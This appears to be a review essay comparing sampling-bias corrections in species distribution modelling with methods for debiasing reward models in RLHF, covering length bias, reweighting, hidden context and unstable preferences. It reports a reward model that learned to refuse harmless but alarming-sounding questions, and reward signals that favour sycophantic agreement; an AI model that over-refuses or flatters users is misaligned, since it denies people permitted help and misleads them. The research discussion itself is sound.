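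Thinning can remove most of a small dataset. *Updated chorology, habitat ecology, conservation assessment and habitat suitability of Centaurea jankae*, a study of a plant in Romania and Bulgaria, required a gap of about 100 metres between records and kept only 27 of 293. *Improving Transferability of Introduced Species’ Distribution Models* used a program that is more likely to remove a record with many others nearby. On average, it left three records of an invasive seaweed in southern Australia.

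The density of records is also an unreliable guide to what should go. In the earlier koala example, a roadside wood has 0.2 records per square kilometre and a remote forest has 0.1, although the forest has four times as many koalas. A modeller who knew that people report one koala in 50 in the wood and one in 400 in the forest could keep every forest record and one wood record in eight. That would leave 0.025 records per square kilometre in the wood and 0.1 in the forest, which is the correct ratio. But modellers usually know only how dense the records are. Keeping records in inverse proportion to their density would make the two places look equally good, because it removes the difference in koalas along with the difference in effort. (This follows from the thinned process.)

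It can be hard to tell whether thinning has helped. In *Large-scale forecasting of Heracleum sosnowskyi habitat suitability under the climate change*, a model of an invasive hogweed had an AUC of 0.877 with all the records and between 0.82 and 0.85 after thinning. The study treats the full model as overfitted and favors the thinned ones. That may be right, since a model tested on clustered records scores higher for predicting where observers go, but the AUC scores alone can't confirm it. Ecologists had no agreed guideline for choosing a correction, so *Mapping Species Distributions with MAXENT Using a Geographically Biased Sample* (Fourcade, Engler and colleagues, 2014) compared five of them on a virtual species, a turtle and a salamander.

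### Reweighting pairs by their measured influence

A developer can reduce the weight of a preference pair in training without deleting it. Choosing pairs by length alone did little for Singhal and colleagues, whose reward model still favoured long answers after they had balanced the data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues measure how much each pair contributes to the bias and set its weight accordingly. They call the method patterning, and they tested it on 74,508 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset:

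1. They train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fit the data well. For each version they record the loss on every training pair and on three groups of test pairs from RM-Bench.
3. If the versions that fit a certain training pair well also do well on one of the test groups, then giving that pair more weight should improve the model on that group.
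4. They decide how the three test losses should change, calculate the weights that would produce this change, and train a new reward model with those weights.

The third step estimates the effect of training pair $j$ on test group $i$ as

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the test group, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair, $L$ the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. The weight of each pair is then

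$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j.$$

Here $d\mu$ is the desired change in the test losses, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, and $\chi^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, gives the smallest change in weights that should produce that change. The main target, $(2, -1, -2)$, was to raise the loss on Easy pairs, where the correct answer has the richer style, and lower it on Normal pairs, where the styles match, and Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the richer style.

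| Training weights | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three test groups | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, fifteen test groups | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three test groups, patterning raised accuracy by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lowered it by 14.0 on Easy pairs. Some loss on Easy pairs is expected, because a model that ignored style could no longer use it to pick the right answer there. But accuracy on Normal pairs also fell slightly, so the new model seems to rely less on style without judging content any better. The scores also overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

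Simply favoring short answers did not work as well. When they based the weights only on the difference in length, accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard pairs but fell to 46.3% on Easy pairs, and the score on RewardBench 2 dropped by 9.4 points. But they did not tune this comparison, so a weaker length weighting might have done better.

Patterning with three groups had one serious side effect, a fall in accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs for harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these pairs, the right response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs whose labels favoured a full answer over a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. More than a quarter had negative weights, which cause the training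 procedure to swap the labels, so the model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

Setting separate targets for five kinds of prompt, which makes fifteen test groups, avoided nearly all of this damage. But the gain on Hard pairs was smaller, and the drop on RewardBench 2 was larger. The procedure also used evidence from a benchmark to swap the labels of 18.1% of the dataset's pairs, compared with 5.3% before.

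These results look less impressive next to those of a reward model of similar size trained on about 40 million newly curated pairs, which got 97.6% of Easy pairs and 93.5% of Hard pairs right. That model used roughly 500 times as much data and a different base model, so the comparison can't show how much careful selection contributed. It does show that a model can do well on Hard pairs without giving up accuracy on Easy ones. Reweighting can change how much existing pairs count, but it can't add a comparison nobody has made, such as one between a short, thorough answer and a long, careless one.

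### Pooling a survey with sightings of many species

Fithian and colleagues add a planned survey to the opportunistic records and analyse both together, for many species at once. For species $k$ at place $s$, the true density $\lambda_k$ and the chance $b_k$ that someone reports an individual are

$$\log \lambda_k(s) = \alpha_k + \beta_k^{\top} x(s), \qquad \log b_k(s) = \gamma_k + \delta^{\top} z(s).$$

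Each species has its own overall abundance $\alpha_k$, its own response $\beta_k$ to the environmental variables $x$, and its own overall reporting rate $\gamma_k$, because collectors may seek out some species more than others. But all species share the same $\delta$, which describes how observers respond to variables such as distance from a road. Fithian and colleagues call this the proportional bias assumption. Under this assumption, if observers record one tree species five times as readily near Sydney as inland, they also record every other tree species five times as readily there.

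The two kinds of record contain different parts of the model. Sightings have density $\lambda_k(s)\,b_k(s)$, as in the thinned process. A survey of a small plot with area $A$ finds the species with probability

$$1 - \exp\big(-A\,\lambda_k(s)\big),$$

which does not depend on $b_k$. The method finds the parameters that make all the surveys and all the sightings jointly most probable.

Suppose a survey shows that one tree species is twice as common inland as on the coast, but people report it ten times as often on the coast. Observers must be oversampling the coast by a factor of 20. A second species has no survey data, but people report it five times as often on the coast. If the same factor applies, it is four times as common inland. Sightings alone could not have shown this, because the coast affects both how common the trees are and how often people report them.

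The problem occurs in southeastern Australia, where the daily temperature range is almost perfectly correlated with the estimated sampling bias. Fithian and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an environmental variable and observers' effort had a correlation of 0.95. Holding the bias covariate constant gave an estimate that was right on average but very imprecise. Adding surveys made the estimate much more precise, and pooling the data for many species worked best.

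They then tested the method on their surveys of 36 eucalypts and related trees, an average of 764 sightings per species, and 40,000 background points. They divided the region into 261 rectangles and predicted the survey results in rectangles left out of the training data. In the main comparison, each model could use 1,000 survey sites for the species being predicted. Averaged over the 23 species in that comparison, AUC was 0.881 with a species' own surveys alone, 0.891 with its sightings added, and 0.905 with data for all 36 species. The pooled model's AUC was within 0.01 of the best method's for every species but one.

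Without any survey data, target-group background had an average AUC of 0.896, only 0.009 lower than the method that used survey data. The difference may be small partly because AUC measures only how well a model ranks places. Estimating how many trees there are still requires at least some survey data for the species, because sightings alone don't determine $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma_k$ separately.

The benefit of pooling was clearest for *Eucalyptus punctata*, which has Sydney at the eastern edge of its range. Without any surveys of this species, the pooled model ranked sites about as well as it did with all of them. The proportional bias assumption was close enough to be useful here, even though the species had more sightings near the coast than the shared bias could explain.

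This works only if the survey records absences. *The Effects of Sampling Bias and Model Complexity on the Predictive Performance* compared Maxent models of plants in New Zealand and got better maps from a small set of herbarium specimens than from a much larger set of ecological surveys, because the surveys had their own strong spatial biases. Maxent uses only the presences. Uneven plot locations would matter much less in Fithian and colleagues' model, which also uses the plots where surveyors didn't find the species.

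### Sharing a bias across raters, tasks or criteria

A developer could set up the same model for human feedback. Ordinary raters would judge many answers on every kind of task, and careful reviewers would judge a small sample on some of them. Let $q_k$ be the true value of an answer on task $k$, including any real value of its length $\ell$. The careful reviewers' choices would depend on the difference in $q_k$, and the ordinary raters' choices on

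$$q_k(x,y_1) - q_k(x,y_2) + \delta\,\big(\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big).$$

Suppose that 100 extra words are worth 0.3 points to ordinary raters of coding answers and nothing to careful reviewers. The bias is then 0.3 points. If ordinary raters of travel advice give 0.5 points for the same 100 words, and the bias is the same, the other 0.2 points reflect something travellers actually want. Length control would remove all 0.5 points, and an ordinary reward model would keep them all. (None of the reward-modelling papers discussed here fits this model, so the parallel is an inference from the equations. CleanRM also combines a few accurate labels with many noisy ones, but it estimates a separate error rate for each response.)

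The assumption of a shared bias would mean something different in each case:

- **Tasks.** Padding would have to impress raters by the same number of points in a legal answer as in a joke. This seems doubtful, because people probably rely more on length when they can't judge the content.
- **Raters.** People could have different values but would need the same weakness for long answers. Fithian and colleagues warn that their assumption would fail if the collectors of one species lived in Sydney and those of another in Newcastle. A doctor and a patient reading the same medical answer may differ in much the same way.
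- **Criteria.** If raters score accuracy, helpfulness and tone separately, length would have to inflate all three scores equally. It might well do more for helpfulness than for tone.

Where both kinds of judgement exist, a developer can check the assumption by letting $\delta$ vary between groups and seeing whether the fit improves. Fithian and colleagues did this for distance from the coast and found clear departures from the assumption for some species. Letting $\delta$ vary across all groups would defeat the purpose, though, because a group without careful reviews has to take its estimate from the others.

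### When people's goals determine their prompts

The best evidence on designed collection in reward modelling comes from the full version of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulation. Raters cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness and tended to write prompts to match. The simulation tested how well a reward model could predict, for example, what the raters who cared about helpfulness would choose on prompts that the other group tended to write.

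The data came from HH-RLHF, which has one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another, with noticeably different prompts, judged for harmlessness. An earlier study had added synthetic labels so that every comparison had a label for both goals. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt. They made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with matches ranging from 100%, as in the original data, down to 50%, where goal and prompt type are unrelated. The models received each rater's goal but not the type of prompt.

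They compared three architectures, all of which start from the numerical representation of a prompt and response produced by Llama 3, an open language model. The base model also receives the rater's goal as an input. The multihead model converts this representation into a set of 512 numbers shared across goals, then uses a separate output layer for each goal. Sharing these numbers should encourage the model to learn features of the text that matter to both groups.

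The adversarial model adds a second network to the multihead design, which tries to guess the rater's goal from the 512 numbers. Goals and prompt types go together in the training data, so the guess will succeed if the numbers reveal the type of prompt. Training therefore rewards the shared network for making the guess fail while still predicting people's choices:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_0,\,w_1}\ \max_{\varphi}\ \ \mathcal{L}_R(\theta, w_0, w_1) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \varphi).$$

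Here $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual preference loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the guesser's loss, $\theta$ are the parameters of the shared network, $\varphi$ are those of the guesser, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are those of the two output layers. The aim is to discard information that only identifies the prompt type and keep information that affects the preference. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons in which the goal and the prompt type did not match.

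| Training comparisons in which goal and prompt type match | Base (%) | Multihead (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 60% | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |

When goals and prompts matched perfectly, all three models did little better than guessing, and the adversarial model did worst. It had no example of a helpfulness judgement on the other kind of prompt, and no amount of processing could make up for that. This is a failure of overlap. (An experiment in the same paper with two correlated qualities of an answer points the same way.)

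A little mixing helped the adversarial model much more than the base model. With 90% matches, the training data had about 1,500 mismatched comparisons for each goal, and the adversarial model gained 5.4 points, more than half of the 10.2 points it gained from complete mixing. The base model gained only one point and needed much more mixing for a larger gain. With 80% matches, the adversarial model was already more accurate (61.3%) than the base model was with goals and prompts fully mixed (60.0%).

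Design and analysis seem to complement each other here, because the architecture was useless without some mismatched data but greatly reduced how much was needed.

On matched comparisons, the adversarial model got 68.4% right when trained on perfectly matched data and 66.3% when trained on fully mixed data. A developer who ran only ordinary tests, on the prompts each group usually writes, would have missed the problem and concluded that mixing the data made the model worse.

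The models in the experiment knew each rater's goal, which made the task easier than it would be in real life. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this, and suggest that developers could infer goals from people's stated reasons, background or past conversations. The added labels were also synthetic, so the results on mismatched comparisons don't directly measure how people would have judged those comparisons.

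In practice, mixing prompts means asking people to judge answers to questions they didn't write. This would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people encourage more sycophancy when they judge answers to their own prompts. However, a stranger may not know what the writer needed. A doctor who asks a brief question about dosage knows why a brief answer was right, but a paid rater may not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend showing people pairs of answers that differ in only one quality, but this has the same difficulties with edited pairs described earlier.

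### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two answers doesn't show why a person made it, so another option is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) do this for robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their example is a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can predict all the choices from colour. A person can add "because it picks up the large box" to show that they chose by size.

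Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the robot's movements, the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$. The reward is the product $\phi^{\top}\theta$, which ReCouPLe splits into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$r_{\parallel} = \frac{(\phi^{\top}\psi)(\psi^{\top}\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}, \qquad r_{\perp} = \phi^{\top}\theta - r_{\parallel}.$$

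Training requires the first part to predict the person's choice by itself. The stricter version also pushes the remainder to be equal for both options, which in effect treats them as tied in everything the reason doesn't mention. The looser version, which suits cases where people have many different reasons, requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than the remainder does.

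The main test used a simulated robot that always had to handle the larger of two cubes. That cube was always red in the training data for picking up a cube and always blue in the data for placing one. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. On the picking task, an ordinary reward model trained on both tasks got 60% of comparisons right, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe got 82%. A simpler method that used the reasons only as an extra training signal got 62%, so most of the gain must have come from how ReCouPLe uses the reasons. Without the requirement on the remainder, ReCouPLe's average accuracy over both tasks fell from 87% to 73%.

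When trained on four tasks, ReCouPLe scored 86% on pulling a cube, below the ordinary model's 91%. But its advantage on the picking task grew when it had 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000. Its accuracy on that task reached 91%, while the other methods barely improved.

ReCouPLe probably got useful information from the differences between tasks as well as from the stated reasons. The language model that encodes "the cube is larger" has no data on the cubes themselves, so if the larger cube had been red in every task, ReCouPLe could have met its training requirements by representing redness along the direction of that phrase. The two tasks shared a reason but had opposite colours, which ruled colour out. Fithian and colleagues' model relies on the reverse pattern, in which the bias stays the same while the species' preferences differ. These are inferences from how the two methods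 work. They suggest that stated reasons may help most when developers collect them across varied situations.

ReCouPLe can work without a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of them, it scored 78% on the picking task, compared with 54% for an ordinary model trained on that task alone. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

However, a program wrote all of these reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. People judging chatbots also may not know what swayed them. Someone impressed by a long answer will probably say it was more thorough, and may believe it. ReCouPLe would then teach the reward model that length is part of thoroughness.

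### The cost, and who supplies the reference sample

Collecting new data can be cheaper than reweighting existing data. Calculating the influence of each pair for patterning took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and every new target requires training another reward model. Developers can reuse the resulting weights for related models. Those from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. Asking raters to make a tenth of their comparisons on someone else's prompts, or to explain a quarter of their choices, looks fairly cheap for a company that already pays them, but is harder for a service that depends on volunteers' clicks.

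It is harder to decide whose judgements to treat as accurate. Fithian and colleagues treat the survey as a "gold standard", which is reasonable for eucalypts because a surveyor is unlikely to miss a large tree. They warn that surveys of other species may miss more individuals in some habitats than in others, which would bias the results. The same problem would arise with human feedback, because the pooled model measures the bias of ordinary raters by how far their judgements differ from those of the careful reviewers. If both groups overrate long answers by the same amount, the estimated bias will be zero.

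Patterning already uses a reference sample, RM-Bench, although Wang and colleagues don't call it that. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, of which 757 are mathematics or coding problems with answers that a program can check. Another 129 test whether a model notices factual errors that the benchmark's makers inserted into one of the answers. The remaining 441 depend on the makers' view of which requests a chatbot should refuse. The benchmark provides good evidence about correctness but almost none about tact, humour or how much detail people want.

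For qualities like these, the reference would have to come from people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would ideally assign prompts and responses at random to a representative sample of the population. Random assignment would break the link between people's goals and the prompts they judge, and a representative sample would keep the most active users from having more influence than others. Neither would remove a weakness that most people share. To do that, developers would also have to change the conditions in which people judge, such as by giving them time and tools to check an answer's claims. Someone would then have to decide which conditions bring out what people really value.

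## Whether preference data can separate incidental context from what people value

Ecological corrections assume that a species has a true distribution, independent of the habits of the people who record it. Correcting a reward model likewise requires separating what people value from what merely accompanied the answers they chose. Sceptics doubt that preference data can support this separation, because many different rewards fit the same choices equally well. They also point out that a preference, unlike a koala's location, may depend on how and when someone asks about it.

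### Many rewards for one set of choices

If raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model will score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. The raters may have wanted the extra detail, or the answer's length alone may have impressed them. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a larger dataset would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

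A developer could separate detail from bulk by adding facts to some answers and filler to others. But if raters still chose the padded answers, the experiment would show only that padding affects their choices, not whether the reward model ought to count it. Better causal inference therefore solves just part of the problem. Under the conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out, a reward model correctly predicts what people would choose, including what they would choose because of padding. (This limit is an inference from their framework, which takes people's potential choices as its target.)

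Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss an extreme version of the problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann described in 2018. In Bradley–Terry terms, let $\kappa$ measure how reliably a person picks what she prefers:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(r_1 - r_2)\big).$$

Changing the sign of both $\kappa$ and $r$ leaves every choice probability the same. Someone who likes accurate answers and usually picks them makes the same choices as someone who likes inaccurate answers but usually picks against that preference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such absurd alternatives.

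We reject the absurd account because of what we know about people in general, not because their choices rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building in that knowledge by treating mistakes as the result of limited time and attention. A choice made after long thought would then count for more than one made at a glance. Ecologists similarly use outside knowledge when they attribute a cluster of roadside koala records mostly to the presence of observers.

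### Features that are partly informative

A feature is partly informative if it helps to predict quality but also varies for other reasons. Length is the usual example. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines a feature $\phi_i$ as spurious if, given the prompt and the other features on a chosen list, it makes no difference to the expected true reward $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big].$$

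Under this definition, length generally counts as relevant because longer answers can be more comprehensive. The paper acknowledges that the definition can't separate useful length from useless length, which would require interventions, trusted labels or stronger assumptions.

The classification also depends on which features are listed. If the list includes a good measure of detail, length may add nothing to it and count as spurious, but without that measure length serves as a proxy for detail and counts as relevant. Some combinations of features, such as fifty exclamation marks in a ten-character answer, are impossible, so no dataset could contain them.

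The length of a response can indicate agreement with the user as well as detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, possibly because disagreeing tactfully takes more words. In data like these, a penalty on length would also favour agreement.

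### When two real qualities go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how well a reward model separates two correlated qualities. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, labelled pairs of answers accordingly, and hid the two scores from the reward model. They varied the correlation between the qualities in the training data, then tested the model on one set of pairs with the same correlation as the training data and another with a negative correlation.

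| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation (%) | Accuracy with a negative correlation (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 9.8 |

As the correlation in training rose, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the ordinary test and by 6.7 points on the pairs that broke the correlation. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would miss the larger fall. The correlation doesn't explain the whole gap between the two accuracies, which was already 4.8 points with no correlation in training. When the two qualities favor different answers, the answers probably differ less in total reward and are harder to rank. The correlation is 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset unmodified.

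This result supports only mild scepticism about whether preference data can separate incidental context from what people value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the problem statistical, because the two qualities never coincide perfectly and unlimited data would reveal their separate weights. People also value both qualities, so nobody had to decide which to ignore.

### A theorem about what raters share

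Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) answer the statistical objection most directly in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden variables underlie each prompt and response, some of them spurious and the rest "bias-free", and prove that a model can recover the bias-free ones under certain conditions.

One theorem applies when the developer can measure a surrogate for the bias, such as length. The surrogate must vary enough that anything depending on the spurious variables becomes more or less likely as the surrogate changes. The model can then recover all the information in the bias-free variables, though possibly in transformed form. But Ng and colleagues define "bias-free" as statistically independent of the surrogate. Thorough answers tend to be long, so if the surrogate is length, the method will treat thoroughness as spurious and discard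 it along with padding.

Their other theorem needs no surrogate and relies instead on differences between raters. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity, length and flattery, and another to accuracy, clarity and formatting. The theorem gives conditions under which a model can recover the variables they share, here accuracy and clarity. Equating the shared variables with the bias-free ones requires two further conditions, the last two in the table.

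| Assumption | How well it fits preference data |
|---|---|
| Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden variables, plus noise, and its distribution reveals the underlying parameters | The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, since a hidden variable could be "closeness to the right length for this task". But most datasets record choices, not rewards. |
| The developer can study each rater's reward separately | Datasets often pool raters anonymously, and often only one user has judged a given response. |
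| The hidden variables vary in every direction | This fails if two features always occur together. |
| Raters' weights also vary in every direction | This is plausible for a large, mixed group and less so for a small team working from one set of guidelines. |
| Every rater responds to every bias-free variable | This fails for any value that only some people hold. |
| No spurious variable influences every rater | This fails for any weakness that everyone shares. |

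The last two assumptions matter most. Ng and colleagues state that nobody could distinguish a spurious factor that influences every rater from a genuine one. If length somewhat impresses every rater, the method will keep length. It will also drop a real value that some raters lack. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Findeis and colleagues' analysis of a rule that favours neutral answers over informative ones. Where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of human choices in one dataset and 40.8% in another. Raters evidently differ about neutrality, so the method might discard it, though many people would call it a value.

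Ecologists who use target-group background assume that patterns shared across many species' records reflect observers' habits, and they cancel those patterns out. Ng and colleagues do the opposite and keep what many raters have in common. This contrast is an inference from the two methods. Both approaches depend on a prior belief about where the bias comes from, which the data alone wouldn't justify.

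Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known surrogate. In one experiment, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers, then varied how often it accompanied the better answer. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a similar test with shoe reviews, the figures were 60%, 31% and 49%. These are clear improvements, but the researchers had planted or selected the misleading features and knew in advance which ones to remove.

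### Preferences that form when someone asks

The philosophical objection would remain even if statistical methods could perfectly separate context from what people value. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of reporting one they already hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and cites a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic, in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher numerical rating. Developers collect both choices and ratings, so the same people could supply evidence for opposite rewards. People also decide differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate".

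Sometimes people may have no preference to measure. In 1964 Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues, which suggests that many people answered without a settled opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, a rater scored a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0.

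Most ratings were steadier than this. When PluriHarms raters judged two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Reward modelling can also work when preferences are unstable. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a Bradley–Terry model can treat this as a weak preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues agree is often reasonable. But it is a problem if the choice varies with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

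Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. Leaving these raters out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether excluding them would produce a better reward model.

One proposal is that a genuine preference should persist over time, survive rewording, predict behaviour and fit with the person's related attitudes. These are sensible tests for noise, but a rater's consistent bias towards long answers could pass all of them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as people's underlying preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a deployed model follows preferences fixed when developers collected them, even as users and the world change.

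### Context hidden from the reward model

A choice can also depend on facts that the reward model never receives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these facts hidden context. They include who the rater is, which criterion she is applying and whether her attention lapsed. If $z$ stands for the hidden context and $u$ for the value of a response in that context, then, ignoring ties,

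$$P(a \succ b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 point to 80% of students and 20 points to each of the rest. Its average value is 3.2 points, yet it loses 80% of its comparisons. If it were worth only one point to the poorer students, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would come out the same. The researchers prove that when context is hidden, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average value, even with unlimited data.

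They also prove that a standard reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs instead ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head.

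Without C in the data, A would have scored highest. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers were in the data. This weakens the protection that comparisons offer against uneven sampling. That protection depends on a flexible enough model, and a single score for each answer can't represent this kind of disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context by estimating a range of values for each response instead of one score. They tested this on HH-RLHF, which has separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in estimated value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When they combined the two without recording which criterion each judgement used, it explained only 53%. Preference data can therefore reveal that context is missing.

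The estimates can also make a reward model more cautious. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In another version of the method, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful response scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But the framework treats a distracted rater and a low-income student alike as sources of variation, so the width of the range doesn't show which of them the developer should listen to.

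### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference data leaves out people's reasons. A preference only ranks options, and a developer who doesn't know the reasons for the ranking can't tell how the preference should extend to new cases. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by separate values, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide.

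People sometimes can't weigh one value against another. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may not prefer either option, yet not see them as equally good, and a single reward score can't represent that. In narrower tasks, such as maths homework, people readily trade correctness against wordiness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work there.

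They also argue that a rater who picks the answer that better follows the instructions is applying a criterion, not reporting everything she wants from life. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow a standard for what a good assistant does, which the people it affects would have to negotiate. On this view, a feature is incidental if the standard gives it no weight, even if every rater likes it. (That definition is an inference from their argument.) This partly answers the philosophical objection, because people can settle on a standard before anyone judges a particular answer. But the standard then comes from outside the preference data, and people may disagree about it.

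### Realised and potential ranges

Ecologists also have to choose what to estimate. Phillips and colleagues distinguish a species' realised distribution, which is where it lives now, from its potential distribution, which is where it could live. The two can differ, for example, because a mountain range kept the species from reaching suitable land or a competitor excluded it. Their test on 226 species measured how well models predicted realised distributions, so a model scored worse if it predicted the species on suitable land it hadn't reached. They add that predictions of the potential distribution usually can't be tested with either sightings or presence–absence surveys.

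The choice of target can decide what counts as a bias. If farmers have cleared the fertile land, a map of where forest species live now should show them mostly on poor soils. On a map of where they could return, the same pattern would be an error. The equivalent for a reward model is the difference between what people choose now and what they would choose with more time and better information. (Phillips and colleagues do not draw this parallel.)

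The reply shows that ecologists also need a purpose before they can call a pattern a bias, but the two fields still differ. Two survey teams that disagree about whether a tree grows on a hillside can go back and look, whereas two ways of asking a question can produce different preferences without either being mistaken. The ecological analogy holds well for qualities of an answer that can be checked, such as whether code runs or a date is right, but it is much weaker for tact or humour.

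### Creature words, length and agreement

OpenAI's reward signal for its Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs that mentioned goblins. If the people who chose that personality enjoyed goblins for their own sake, the reward was right for them, and the error was letting the goblins spread to responses for everyone else. If they wanted playfulness, the goblins were incidental, and a pun would have pleased them as much. OpenAI could have checked by asking those users to compare goblin jokes with equally playful jokes about something else.

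Even that test could miss the problem, because raters may enjoy a goblin in one conversation and tire of it by the tenth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences that extend over time are hard to express with ordinary reward functions. To catch this, raters would have to judge a long run of conversations instead of one answer. Still, hardly anyone would argue that a good answer about tax law needs a goblin, so this is the easiest of the three cases.

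Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, require a reward to be independent of length only when answers are equally correct, so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer win. To test this, they used school maths problems with a short correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a wordy correct one (477 words). An older reward model favoured the wordy solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a bias towards wordiness, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

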